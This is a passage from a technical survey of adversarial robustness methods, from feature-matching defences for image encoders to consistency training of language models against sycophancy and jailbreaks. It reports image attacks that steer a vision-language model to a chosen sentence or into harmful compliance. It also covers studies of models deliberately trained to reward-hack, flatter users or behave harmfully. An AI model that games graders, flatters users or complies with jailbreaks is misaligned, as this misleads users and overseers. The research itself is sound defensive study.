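Matching the frozen partner network gave higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than matching the jointly trained one. The frozen partner was an ensemble of two networks and the other was a single ResNet-18, so the choice of partner may explain part of the difference.

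For their AutoAttack results, Cui and colleagues combined LBGAT with TRADES and set the weight of the KL term to zero. This version reached 88.22% clean and 52.86% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.92% and 52.64% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.03% and 27.05%, compared with 56.50% and 26.87%. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 and 13.5 points higher, with almost the same robustness. Raising the KL weight to 6 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 29.34% but lowered clean accuracy by nearly ten points.

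On CIFAR-10, adding a classification loss for the robust network lowered its accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The partner's logits therefore seem to be a better training signal than the labels, at least in this setting.

### ARREST: staying close to the starting point

ARREST copies hidden activations instead of logits. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, trained a network normally, kept a frozen copy, and then trained the network on PGD examples for 20 epochs with the loss

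L(θ, x′, y) + λ · d(h(x′), h₀(x))

Here h₀ gives the frozen copy's activations just before the final pooling step, λ is 50, and d is one minus the absolute value of the cosine similarity. The attack maximises only the classification loss.

A second component, noisy replay, limits how far the clean activations drift. When the angle between h(x) and h₀(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 30 degrees, training replaces the attacked image with a copy of the clean image plus random noise. When the clean image was used without noise, the network failed to become robust. Suzuki and colleagues used noisy replay only in the first ten epochs, to limit the loss of robustness.

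They also tested each component separately. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.53 / 0% | 95.37 / 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 84.71 / 44.19% | 87.14 / 44.04% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.08 / 45.36% | 87.54 / 48.74% |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 85.11 / 46.01% | 88.52 / 50.20% |
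| Fine-tuning with noisy replay | 85.52 / 45.29% | 88.94 / 48.63% |
| ARREST (both) | 86.63 / 46.14% | 90.24 / 50.20% |

This ablation compares training with and without the penalty, which the experiments on MRnet, MPAT and AR-AT did not do. Adding the penalty to fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point for both networks, and robust accuracy by 0.7 points for one and 1.5 for the other. These gains are small, but clean and robust accuracy rose together. Fine-tuning alone gave the WideResNet a larger gain in robustness over training from scratch, though part of that may come from the shorter adversarial training, since Rice and colleagues found that stopping early reduces overfitting.

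Suzuki and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to the logits instead of the hidden activations, without noisy replay. The WideResNet then reached 87.45% clean and 49.62% robust accuracy, which is 1.1 and 0.6 points lower than with matched hidden activations.

The ARREST paper checks that the method preserves the original representation by comparing each robust network's clean activations with those of the normally trained one. The average cosine similarity was 0.901 for ARREST, 0.753 for fine-tuning alone and 0.255 for adversarial training from scratch. The paper attributes the 0.255 to the different distributions of clean and adversarial images. But networks that start from different random weights generally assign different features to the same unit, so even two normally trained networks could have a low similarity. Comparing ARREST with fine-tuning alone avoids this problem because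 both start from the same weights.

On CIFAR-100, ARREST reached 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy. AR-AT without weight averaging was slightly worse on both measures, but slightly better than ARREST on CIFAR-10. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains, since ARREST's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still five points below normal training.

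### Shared and separate weights

Waseda and colleagues suggest that LBGAT and ARREST work because a separate network solves the two problems that AR-AT addresses with a stop-gradient and split normalisation. To test this, they varied how many layers the clean and adversarial branches shared, from none to all. With shared weights, it was hard to reach high robustness using either the plain penalty or AR-AT without split normalisation. Both did better with separate networks. The full AR-AT did not need a second network and improved when the branches shared layers.

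In the single-unit example for AR-AT, the two pulls nearly cancelled because both acted on the same weights. With two networks, the pull on the clean activation changes only the partner, which the defender discards after training. If the partner is frozen, that pull has no effect. Each network also has its own normalisation layers, so clean and adversarial statistics do not mix.

An experiment by Cui and colleagues fits this explanation. When LBGAT's two networks shared convolutional weights but kept separate normalisation layers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 27.05% to 24.02%. Sharing brought back the conflicting pull, and LBGAT has no stop-gradient to remove it. However, a second network also adds capacity for learning clean images, and neither experiment separates this effect from the others.

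Training a network to match a separate one doesn't necessarily make its own clean and perturbed activations more similar. Waseda and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.9236 between the two in a network trained with LBGAT, lower than the 0.9423 for ordinary adversarial training. LBGAT's loss compares f(x′) with g(x) and never uses f(x).

### FARE: a loss with no labels

LBGAT and ARREST defend classifiers with a fixed list of classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to CLIP, whose image encoder many other systems use as a component. CLIP gives an image and its description similar embeddings, so it can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and chooses the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

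An earlier defence, TeCoA by Mao and colleagues, trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs using the cross-entropy of these similarities. Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems. TeCoA's loss involves only the ImageNet classes, so training may distort the embeddings in ways that harm recognition of other classes. Cosine similarity also ignores an embedding's length, so training can arbitrarily change the lengths, which other systems that use the encoder may depend on.

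Their method, FARE, has a single term:

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and z is a perturbed version of x. FARE's attack maximises the distance that training then reduces, unlike ARREST's attack. FARE has no classification loss, so it needs no penalty weight. The perturbation size ε controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

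Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet without its labels, using ten PGD steps per image. Two passes through the data were enough and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### Replacing the encoder without retraining

Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo answer questions about images and write captions. In both, an image encoder passes its output through connecting layers to a language model. These layers were trained on embeddings from a frozen CLIP encoder, so a new encoder can replace CLIP's if it produces nearly the same embeddings.

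FARE's loss encourages this even though it contains no separate term for clean images. The unperturbed image x is one of the permitted values of z, so

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Reducing the worst-case distance therefore also limits how far the clean embedding can move. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that zero-shot classification changes little when this movement is small. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most

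2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

On ImageNet test images, the average squared movement of the clean embedding was 32.7 for FARE and 236.9 for TeCoA, both trained with perturbations of size 2/255. By comparison, an attack of size 4/255 moved the original encoder's embeddings by 903.8.

However, the inequality covers only the single vector per image that FARE's loss compares. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors that the encoder produces for all parts of the image, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer. The evidence that the new encoder works in these models is therefore experimental. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including all the vectors in the loss required more computation without improving results.

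### Clean and robust results

The table gives scores on clean images, then under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255. For LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, each score averages results on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. It combines answer accuracy with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, so it isn't a percentage. The last column is average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets.

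| Image encoder | LLaVA | OpenFlamingo | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 / 2.3 / 1.0 | 53.0 / 1.0 / 0.4 | 73.1 / 0 / 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 / 28.3 / 19.0 | 46.4 / 17.9 / 13.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 / 33.2 / 20.1 | 51.4 / 19.7 / 11.9 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 / 33.1 / 24.0 | 41.9 / 16.5 / 13.7 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9% |
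| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 / 36.2 / 26.3 | 47.5 / 18.4 / 14.3 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4% |

FARE lost 6.1 points of clean zero-shot accuracy when trained with perturbations of 2/255 and 12.0 points at 4/255, while TeCoA lost 13.1 and 18.9. At the same perturbation size, FARE always did better on clean images but was sometimes less robust. FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255 have similar clean scores, so comparing them is fairer. In that comparison, FARE was better on all nine measures, with its largest leads in LLaVA under attack.

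The loss of clean accuracy was uneven across datasets. With FARE trained at 2/255, accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. This dataset accounts for almost half of the average loss across all 13 datasets. FARE keeps embeddings stable on the ImageNet photographs it trains on, and satellite images look very different from those.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as "Sell your stocks", by perturbing an image. Against the original encoder, a 10,000-step attack with a perturbation size of 2/255 succeeded for all 150 combinations of image and sentence. Against FARE trained at 2/255, the attack never succeeded at that size and succeeded 2% of the time at 4/255. Against FARE trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either size. The number of steps mattered, as it had for logit pairing. With 500 steps, the attack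 on the original encoder at 2/255 succeeded only 59.3% of the time.

### Successors to FARE

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali et al., 2025) found that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training, especially with perturbation sizes of 8/255 or more. This may happen because the original encoder's embeddings move so far under attack that the first updates are large and disturb the clean embeddings too. Adding λ · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² to the loss improved clean accuracy, but each gain came with a steep drop in robustness.

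LORE keeps FARE's loss and limits the movement of each clean embedding instead:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖²

A small extra network sets the weight of this limit separately for each image. Training raises the weight for images whose embeddings have moved too far and lowers it for the others. The table compares the two methods on clean images and under attacks of size 2/255 and 4/255. The CLIP encoder is smaller than the one above, and its figures are zero-shot averages. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without captions, and its figures are for ImageNet.

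| Encoder and training size | FARE | LORE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2/255 | 54.1 / 26.7 / 9.4% | 57.0 / 29.6 / 10.8% |
| CLIP, 4/255 | 44.7 / 30.1 / 18.2% | 50.2 / 35.0 / 22.5% |
| DINOv2 (small), 4/255 | 69.2 / 51.2 / 30.7% | 77.3 / 50.0 / 30.3% |
| DINOv2 (small), 8/255 | 55.1 / 42.7 / 30.0% | 75.1 / 48.8 / 36.8% |
| DINOv2 (base), 8/255 | 69.4 / 57.8 / 44.1% | 80.5 / 59.7 / 48.5% |

LORE improved clean accuracy in every row and robust accuracy in all but one, with the largest gains in clean accuracy at 8/255. A limit on the clean embedding can only rule out solutions that FARE could also find, so a perfect optimiser would gain no robustness from it. Khodabandeh and colleagues conclude that the limit helps training avoid poor solutions. Its formal guarantee is weak, because the cosine similarity between an image and a text can still change by up to 0.63 when ρ = 0.1.

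Starting with small perturbations and gradually increasing them can also avoid early damage. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) combines this schedule with FARE's fixed target in models that recognise where a photograph was taken. It cites Ngnawé and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a fragile model at the full perturbation size from the start transfers poorly to new tasks.

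Other successors to FARE use text again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RAAT) argue in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* that matching image embeddings alone gives limited protection against attacks on the link between images and text. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's squared distance and adds a loss that pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards that of its caption and away from that of the most similar other caption in the batch. They report that DAFT is more robust than earlier methods in classification, captioning and question answering. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, keeps their embeddings aligned and combines them.

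LEAF, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses the same kind of distance as FARE for CLIP's text encoder. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies FARE's approach to models that turn images and instructions into actions. It trains on images containing adversarial patches and adds a loss term that keeps clean embeddings near those of the original encoder. As with FARE, the new encoder replaces the old one without further training of the rest of the model.

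### Inherited errors

If FARE's loss reached zero, the new encoder would classify every training image as CLIP does, including those that CLIP gets wrong. On ImageNet, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 74.9%, and FARE trained at 2/255 came close with 74.2%. TeCoA, which was trained on the same images with their labels, reached 80.2%. TeCoA was also more robust on ImageNet, with 62.3% accuracy under an attack of 2/255, compared with 46.1% for FARE.

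The problem is clearest where the original encoder is barely better than guessing. On PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images, CLIP had 52.0% accuracy. FARE trained at 4/255 had 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under an attack of 2/255. FARE's accuracy did not fall under attack, but only because it was already at chance level.

Labels can correct some of these errors in ARREST, which includes them in the robust network's loss, and in LBGAT, which uses them to train the partner. BGAT and FARE have no such correction. Inherited errors are probably not the main problem yet for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, since the normally trained models have about 95% clean accuracy and the robust networks reach at most about 90%. They matter more for FARE, and Khodabandeh and colleagues list the dependence on a good original model among LORE's limitations.

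FARE also preserves unwanted behaviour in the larger model. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests and an image optimised to make it comply. With image changes of up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE trained at 4/255. With an unaltered image, it complied with 12 using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. FARE therefore removed most of the attack's effect but did not reduce compliance when there was no attack.

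## Activation consistency training in language models

A small change to a prompt can make a language model err, much as a small perturbation can fool an image classifier. A model may answer a question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer because the user mentions preferring it (sycophancy). It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when other text surrounds it (a jailbreak). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats both as failures of consistency. If the model behaves well on the plain prompt, that behaviour can serve as the training target for the altered prompt.

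They compared two ways of doing this, one that matches the text the model produces and another, activation consistency training (ACT), that matches its hidden activations. ACT takes its target from the model's initial weights, much as ARREST and FARE use a frozen copy of the starting network.

### Matching the output

Irpan and colleagues call the plain prompt "clean" and the altered one "wrapped". A clean prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is and offer two options. The wrapped version adds a sentence in which the user says they like the wrong option.

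The method that matches text is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). The initial model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of that same answer, y, after the wrapped prompt:

BCT loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

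Here yₜ is the answer's t-th token (a word or part of a word). The method needs no correct labels, because the target is the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong. Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias and found that training on one also reduced the other eight. However, BCT needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and for some biases none exists. For example, a model may prefer options in a certain position, but any list of options has to be in some order.

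Using the model's own answers also avoids training it on worse ones. Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same prompts. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When trained on its own answers instead, it scored 89.1%.

### The activation loss

A transformer keeps a vector for every token. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is known as the residual stream. ACT compares the residual stream for the two prompts:

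ACT loss = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped; θ) − sg(hₜ,ₗ(clean; θ₀))‖²

Here hₜ,ₗ is the vector for token t after layer l, θ is the current weights and θ₀ the initial ones. Irpan and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.0001. Since θ₀ never changes, the target would be constant even without the stop-gradient, sg. The fixed target prevents the two problems that the plain penalty had in image classifiers: the clean activations cannot move towards the wrapped ones, and the network cannot lower the loss by making all its activations alike.

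Unlike FARE's loss, ACT's doesn't directly limit how far the model's behaviour on clean inputs can drift. ACT trains only on wrapped prompts, so researchers have to measure clean accuracy separately.

The average covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share. In the arithmetic example, these are the question and its options. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all token positions, training diverged. They don't explain why, but before the shared ending the prompts contain different words, so the penalty would train the network to represent one word as another. Every prompt finishes with the same marker, so there is always at least one token to compare. If the added text comes last, the prompts share little else, which makes ACT less effective.

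ACT trains on wrapped prompts prepared in advance, without searching for the wrapping that would raise the loss most, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues selected prompts that the initial model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, but they didn't update this selection as the model changed. ACT is therefore closer to MPAT's prepared rewrites than to PGD training. It also doesn't depend on the manifold argument, since a user who mentions a wrong answer has written an ordinary sentence.

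### The patching test

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, on a clean prompt and saved its activations. They then ran it on the wrapped prompt, replaced its activations with the saved ones, and let it answer without further patching.

The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time with patching at every layer, 65% with patching only at layer 20, and 49% without patching. Matching many layers therefore seemed better than matching one.

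Irpan and colleagues write in the text of their paper that they patched all positions in the prompt, but a figure caption mentions only the shared ending. They suggest that some of the remaining 14% of cases arose when the answer's tokens attended to the user's suggestion. This explanation fits the caption better, because patching every position at every layer would have left hardly any trace of the suggestion to attend to.

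ACT raised the same model's rate of avoiding the suggestion from 48.9% to 64.0%, about two fifths of the gain from patching. Updating weights only in the second half of the layers raised it to 60.0%.

Even a perfect match over the shared ending would guarantee little about a long answer. The model computes the probabilities for its first output token from the last layer's activation at the final prompt token, so if ACT's loss were zero, these probabilities would be the same as the initial model's on the clean prompt. The second output token, however, can attend to every earlier token, including the added text, whose activations the loss does not constrain. The first token may be enough for a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, but a refusal has to continue for the whole reply, which may be one reason ACT worked less well on jailbreaks.

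### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three collections, modified so that the user prefers a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table shows how often the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on unmodified questions.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
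| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0% | 61.7 / 61.6% | 64.0 / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9% | 80.0 / 78.7% | 82.4 / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9% | 74.0 / 66.0% | 73.3 / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4% | 79.5 / 82.3% | 80.1 / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3% | 89.2 / 89.1% | 86.7 / 87.8% |

ACT and BCT performed about equally well on the Gemma models, with gains of 10 to 15 percentage points. ACT also raised clean accuracy on three of the four, although it trains only on prompts, not answers. On Gemini, which was initially less sycophantic, ACT gained only 0.7 points (within the margin of error) and lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. BCT did better than ACT on both measures there.

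### Results on jailbreaks

BCT's advantage was much larger on jailbreaks. The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over two collections of harmful requests with jailbreak text. It then shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered, averaged over two collections of requests that look harmful.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 / 82.5% | 9.5 / 79.8% | 19.4 / 81.6% |
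| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 / 83.9% | 10.5 / 81.3% | 19.1 / 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 / 93.8% | 27.0 / 89.2% | 57.8 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 / 95.1% | 14.7 / 91.2% | 47.5 / 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 / 93.8% | 5.7 / 75.5% | 38.1 / 88.3% |

ACT cut attack success by more than half on the two Gemma 2 models but by only 18% to 34% on the three newer ones. It hardly changed the share of harmless requests that the Gemma models answered. On Gemini this share fell by 5.5 points, although the difference is uncertain because the two collections contain only 191 requests in total.

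BCT made Gemini refuse many more harmless requests, partly because Irpan and colleagues chose the final model by a combined score for safety and helpfulness on other data. Some BCT runs with different settings lost less helpfulness and gained less safety. But no ACT run on Gemini came close to BCT's low rate of successful attacks, so BCT is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to stop jailbreaks.

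Gemini tended to decline directly after BCT, whereas after ACT it more often explained its refusal or played along without giving useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself judged the responses. Irpan and colleagues labelled a sample of difficult cases by hand and agreed with 91% of its judgements about unsafe answers and 79% of those about refusals.

The test attacks included some types that had not appeared in training, but they were a fixed set that nobody adapted to the trained models. Experience with logit pairing suggests that an attacker who did adapt them could succeed more often, so the reported attack success rates for both ACT and BCT may be too low.

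### Different changes to the same network

ACT and BCT seem to teach the network different things. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the activations for the two prompts moved further apart, and training with ACT did little to reduce the BCT loss. A network can therefore become less sycophantic while its activations become less similar. Similarly, AR-AT's image classifiers became more robust even though their clean and adversarial activations were further apart than under the plain penalty.

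Combining the ACT and BCT losses on Gemini gave 6.6% attack success and 75.7% of harmless requests answered, almost the same as BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that BCT's gradient overwhelmed ACT's, because the weight that works best for ACT alone is so small. They did not test other ways of balancing the losses, so a combination might still help.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison of losses and added two internal penalties. One matches the values inside each MLP, after its non-linear function and before the result returns to the residual stream. For these values m in the model being trained and m₀ in the initial one, the penalty is

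1 − (m · m₀) / (‖m‖ ‖m₀‖)

averaged over shared tokens and layers. They kept the MLP's own weights frozen and trained only the attention weights, so the network could lower the penalty only by changing which information attention brings in.

The other penalty matches attention itself. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it can attend to. The weights add up to one, so they can be compared like probabilities. Gautam and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

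JSD(a, a₀) = ½ KL(a ‖ b) + ½ KL(a₀ ‖ b), with b = ½ (a + a₀)

Suppose a head splits its attention 50/50 between two tokens on the wrapped prompt, but 90/10 on the clean one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is then 0.10. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence can be infinite if one distribution gives zero weight to a token that has some weight in the other.

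Gautam and colleagues tested all four methods on sycophancy. The table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a wrong MMLU answer when the user suggested it.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | MLP matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
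| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Gautam and colleagues found that ACT almost removed the effect of the suggestion in all five models and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. BCT had little effect on most of the models. This contradicts Irpan and colleagues, who found the two methods nearly tied, including on two of the same models. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on weight matrices for one pass through 4,000 prompts, which may have been too little training for BCT. Their result is good evidence that ACT can reduce multiple-choice sycophancy, but weaker evidence that it is better than a well-tuned BCT.

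The benefit also shrank on a different test, in which users describe themselves and ask for an opinion. On this test, 50% agreement would mean no sycophancy, but ACT lowered agreement only from about 90% to 80%, averaged over the five models.

The three internal penalties seem to change the network in similar ways. Training with any one of them reduced the other two losses. Gautam and colleagues measured the average shift in activations that each method caused in Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the shifts from the internal methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The similarity between BCT's shift and theirs was close to zero, and in a deeper layer BCT's shift pointed partly in the opposite direction.

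They then patched a single residual-stream activation from the ACT model into the original model. On questions that only the trained model had answered correctly, this patch recovered 78% of the correct answers. Most of ACT's effect on sycophancy therefore passes through a fairly narrow route, and the MLP and attention penalties also act through it. This may be why alternating two internal penalties, or applying one after the other, gave no consistent improvement.

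The study does not reliably show how well ACT works against jailbreaks. One table lists average attack success rates for ACT of 25%, 23% and 36% on three test sets, the same as for BCT. According to the caption of a more detailed table, the study did not evaluate ACT on jailbreaks, so the ACT row in the first table is probably a copying error. On one of the test sets, the attention penalty lowered attack success in four of the five models but raised it from 6% to 27% in the fifth, which had refused almost everything before training.

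### Where matching activations fails

Gautam and colleagues also studied a fault that builds up over a conversation. Earlier work had found that a Gemma model's replies begin to express distress when users keep rejecting its answers. Gautam and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B 20 turns of neutral rejection, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for frustration. The table shows the share of replies at turn 20 that scored at least 5. The second column shows a control model trained on ordinary instructions without a consistency loss.

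| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | BCT | ACT | MLP matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 89.6% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| Maths puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 90.7% |

BCT removed the fault. ACT made it clearly worse on open-ended requests, but ordinary training also raised the rate by 16 points, so matching activations may not explain the whole increase. On maths puzzles, ACT's rate at turn 20 fell slightly, contrary to the paper's text, but its average score over all 20 turns worsened from 4.50 to 5.31.

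The paper's explanation is that a long conversation has no clean counterpart to match. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so the clean run has no activations corresponding to the earlier answers and rejections that the wrapped prompt adds. Many sets of weights could satisfy the penalty without producing calm replies. The penalty also treats every number in an activation alike, though perhaps only a few affect the tone. BCT avoids both problems because its target is a calm reply. This account is plausible, but Gautam and colleagues did not test it, for example by matching only the activations related to tone.

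They also measured whether this training changed how often the model refuses harmful requests, but reported the results in two incompatible ways. In the appendix, BCT raises the refusal rate from 0.49 to 0.87, an improvement, while ACT lowers it to 0.34. The main text instead gives 0.49 and 0.87 as rates of successful attacks, which would make BCT harmful. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 0.34 figure is not reliable evidence that ACT made the model less safe.

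In another test, facts in the prompt led a Gemma model to answer as a historical or fictional figure. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, the model took on the identity 93% of the time before training, 39% after ACT and never after BCT. ACT's success varied widely between figures.

More fundamentally, the three internal penalties have no effect when the misleading text comes after the prompt, at the start of the model's reply. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so this text cannot change any activation in the prompt. The clean and wrapped activations there are identical, and the penalties are zero from the start. BCT can still work because it compares outputs at later positions. In Gautam and colleagues' test, BCT eliminated the extra compliance that such text caused in two models. After ACT, the extra compliance fell only from 52% to 50% in one model and rose from 36%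 to 80% in the other. A penalty of zero has no gradient and cannot change the weights, so something else in the training or testing must have caused the rise.

### When copying clean behaviour preserves a fault

ACT and BCT both assume that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Suppose a fault appears in 60% of its answers to wrapped prompts. If training made the model treat every wrapped prompt exactly like its clean version, this rate would become equal to the rate on clean prompts. The fault would fall to 5% of answers if the clean rate were 5%, stay at 60% if the clean rate were also 60%, and rise to 80% if the clean rate were 80%.

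Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that training could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they avoided this by keeping a harmful request only if the model had refused its clean form, so c was zero in the training data. This filter cannot remove faults that developers fail to recognise in the clean answers, and those faults become part of the target, as CLIP's errors did in FARE.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested models that have faults before consistency training begins. They fine-tuned open-weight models to create 108 deliberately faulty ones and applied seven consistency methods. Besides ACT and BCT, these included five that train a model on its own selected or revised answers. They studied four faults:

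- Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, such as writing code that only passes the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- The spurious correlation was between the sentiment of restaurant reviews and whether they mention "ambiance".
- The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, including wrong ones.

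The table shows the average rate of each fault before consistency training and the average change afterwards. Each result for ACT and BCT comes from 20 runs.

| Fault | Rate before | Change with ACT | ACT runs that reduced it | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 points | 20 of 20 | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 points | 19 of 20 | −17.5 points |
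| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 points | 6 of 20 | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 points | 2 of 20 | +10.0 points |

ACT's effects on reward hacking, emergent misalignment and sycophancy are too consistent to be due to chance, but its effect on the spurious correlation could be. Its effect on sycophancy is in the opposite direction to the one Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier experiments used models that mostly gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas their own models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic.

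This explanation fits the general rule but not the paper's example, in which the clean prompt is just a request for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the wrapped prompt adds a wrong proposed answer. Because the clean prompt contains no answer to agree with, copying the model's behaviour on it should reduce sycophancy, unless training had also damaged the model's ability to solve the problem.

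MMLU scores in the appendix suggest such damage. They average 28.2% after ACT and 25.7% after BCT, compared with about 52% for the other five methods and 25% for guessing. A model that can no longer do arithmetic cannot correct a user's arithmetic, and one that has lost most of its abilities may also stop exploiting tests. Part of ACT's apparent success against reward hacking could therefore come from a general loss of ability. However, the same 482 runs of the other five methods average about 52% when grouped by method and about 33% when grouped by starting model, so some of the MMLU figures must be wrong, possibly including those for ACT.

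If the damage was real, a difference in the loss may have caused it. Irpan and colleagues took the clean activations from the initial weights. Africa and Mani's description of their training procedure suggests that they used the current weights instead, with a stop-gradient but no frozen copy, so the target could drift as the model trained. A network that gave every prompt the same activations would have zero loss under their version but a large loss under the original.

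Africa and Mani also offer a broader explanation for why consistency methods reduce some faults and strengthen others, suggesting that training removes behaviour that varies between contexts and reinforces behaviour that stays the same. When two models of different sizes wrote training answers for the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, by a measure based on KL divergence. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. This is only indirect evidence for ACT, because it compares different models rather than clean and wrapped prompts.

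Their main conclusion about mechanism was that much of the benefit came from training a model on its own answers. Doing this without selecting the most consistent answers reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. Such training cannot explain ACT's effects either, because ACT never trains on answers.

The results may also change with scale. Africa and Mani ran ACT only on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The five answer-based methods usually reduced reward hacking in smaller models, but increased it by 23 points on average in models with 70 billion parameters. It is unknown whether ACT's effect would also reverse.

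Imran, Gupta and colleagues, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), try to avoid copying a single clean response. They train a model to show a behaviour equally often across related prompts, without matching whole answers or activations, so they don't need exact pairs of clean and wrapped prompts. But equal rates alone do not make a fault rare, because it could be equally common across all the prompts.

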